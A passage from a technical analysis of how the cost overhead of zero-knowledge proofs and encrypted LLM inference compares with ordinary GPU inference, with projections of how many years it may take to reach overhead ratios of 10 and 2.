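If proofs and ordinary inference both get twice as cheap, the overhead ratio stays the same. It can even rise while proofs get cheaper.

Many improvements to ordinary inference don't help a prover. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* describes software changes that made Maverick four times as fast on the same generation of GPU. One was speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. This speeds up generation, but the prover must still prove the computation for every token in the finished text. Another was using 8-bit floating-point numbers, which suit the GPU's matrix units but not a prover's field arithmetic.

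GPU makers are widening this gap. Daksha and colleagues note that each recent generation has added lower-precision formats to the matrix units, such as 8-bit floating point on the H100 and 6-bit on Blackwell. They also report that Blackwell's general-purpose cores dropped native support for 32-bit integers, which would hurt both proofs and encryption. Blackwell must still be usable for this work, since Sable and Bel-0 both run on it.

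The effect on the ratio could be large. If an H100 decodes 2,000 tokens a second, the higher of the speeds assumed earlier, FlashProve's ratio against decode is 18. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Reports Blackwell Surpasses 1000 TPS/User Barrier with Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* (2025) gives a maximum of 72,000 tokens a second for Maverick on eight B200s, or 9,000 per GPU. If the provider moved both decoding and proving to B200s, and proving sped up by a factor of 2.4, in line with memory speed, FlashProve would prove about 260 tokens a second, but its ratio would rise to 34.

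A comparison of 2024 with 2026 shows the same thing for prefill. Suppose ordinary inference uses half the GPU's maximum rate in both years, with 16-bit numbers on zkLLM's A100 and 8-bit numbers on FlashProve's H100. The baseline is then about 0.0128 picoseconds per parameter per token in 2024 and 0.0020 in 2026, and the ratios are

$$2024:\quad 30 \div 0.0128 \approx 2{,}400$$

$$2026:\quad 0.56 \div 0.0020 \approx 280.$$

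Proving time fell 54-fold, but the ratio fell only about 8.5-fold, or 2.8 times a year instead of seven. (The second ratio is higher than FlashProve's measured 72 because vLLM reached only about 13 per cent of the H100's maximum rate in Anthropic's test.)

Smaller models reduce the cost of ordinary inference more than the cost of proofs. If a new model gives equally good answers with a tenth of the parameters, ordinary prefill needs about a tenth of the computation. zkLLM's proving time fell only from 713 seconds for OPT-13B to 221 seconds for OPT-1.3B. The customer would pay less than a third as much for the proof, but the ratio of proving cost to inference cost would roughly triple. For someone who buys proofs occasionally, the price matters more than the ratio.

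### What it would take to reach 10 and 2

FlashProve's ratio of 72 would have to fall by a factor of 7.2 to reach 10, and by a factor of 36 to reach 2. That assumes the price of ordinary inference stays still. NVIDIA's fourfold speedup gives a 2025 estimate of how far it can move: at an unchanged GPU price, each token would cost a quarter as much. If proofs became six times cheaper over the same period, the new ratio would be

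$$\text{inference at the same price:}\quad 72 \div 6 = 12$$

$$\text{inference at a quarter of the price:}\quad 72 \times 4 \div 6 = 48.$$

The fourfold gain is in one user's decoding speed, so prefill speed probably improved less. The next table therefore gives the years needed under several assumptions.

| Proofs get cheaper each year by | Ordinary inference gets cheaper each year by | Years to a ratio of 10 | Years to a ratio of 2 |
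|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | nothing | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 7 times | 2 times | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 7 times | 4 times | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 4 times | nothing | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 times | nothing | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 times | 2 times | never | never |

A ratio of 10 within a few years looks plausible, but a ratio of 2 is much harder because it leaves the prover very little time to handle its own data. For a 16,384-token text, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers, which take up 2.4 TB at four bytes each. Moving that much data through its GPU's memory once takes about 1.3 seconds. Ordinary prefill of the same text takes roughly 1.8 seconds at the speed measured for 4,096 tokens, so a ratio of 2 allows 3.7 seconds for the entire proof. The prover could move the data fewer than three times in that period, even if lookups and hashing took no time. A ratio of 10 would allow about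 18 seconds, enough for 14 passes. Faster code might therefore bring the ratio to 10, but reaching 2 would probably require protocols that commit to far fewer numbers, or models designed to need fewer.

Encrypted inference needs a much larger cost reduction. Bel-0's ratio of 94,000 against fully loaded GPUs would have to fall by a factor of 9,400 to reach 10, or 47,000 to reach 2. If the cost of encrypted inference fell fivefold every year, the top of the estimated range, and ordinary inference didn't improve, the ratio would reach 10 in about six years and 2 in about seven. If the cost of ordinary inference also halved every year, this would take about 10 and 12 years. Long before then, the size of the ciphertexts would limit further progress, because even a chip with unlimited arithmetic speed would spend most of its time moving data.
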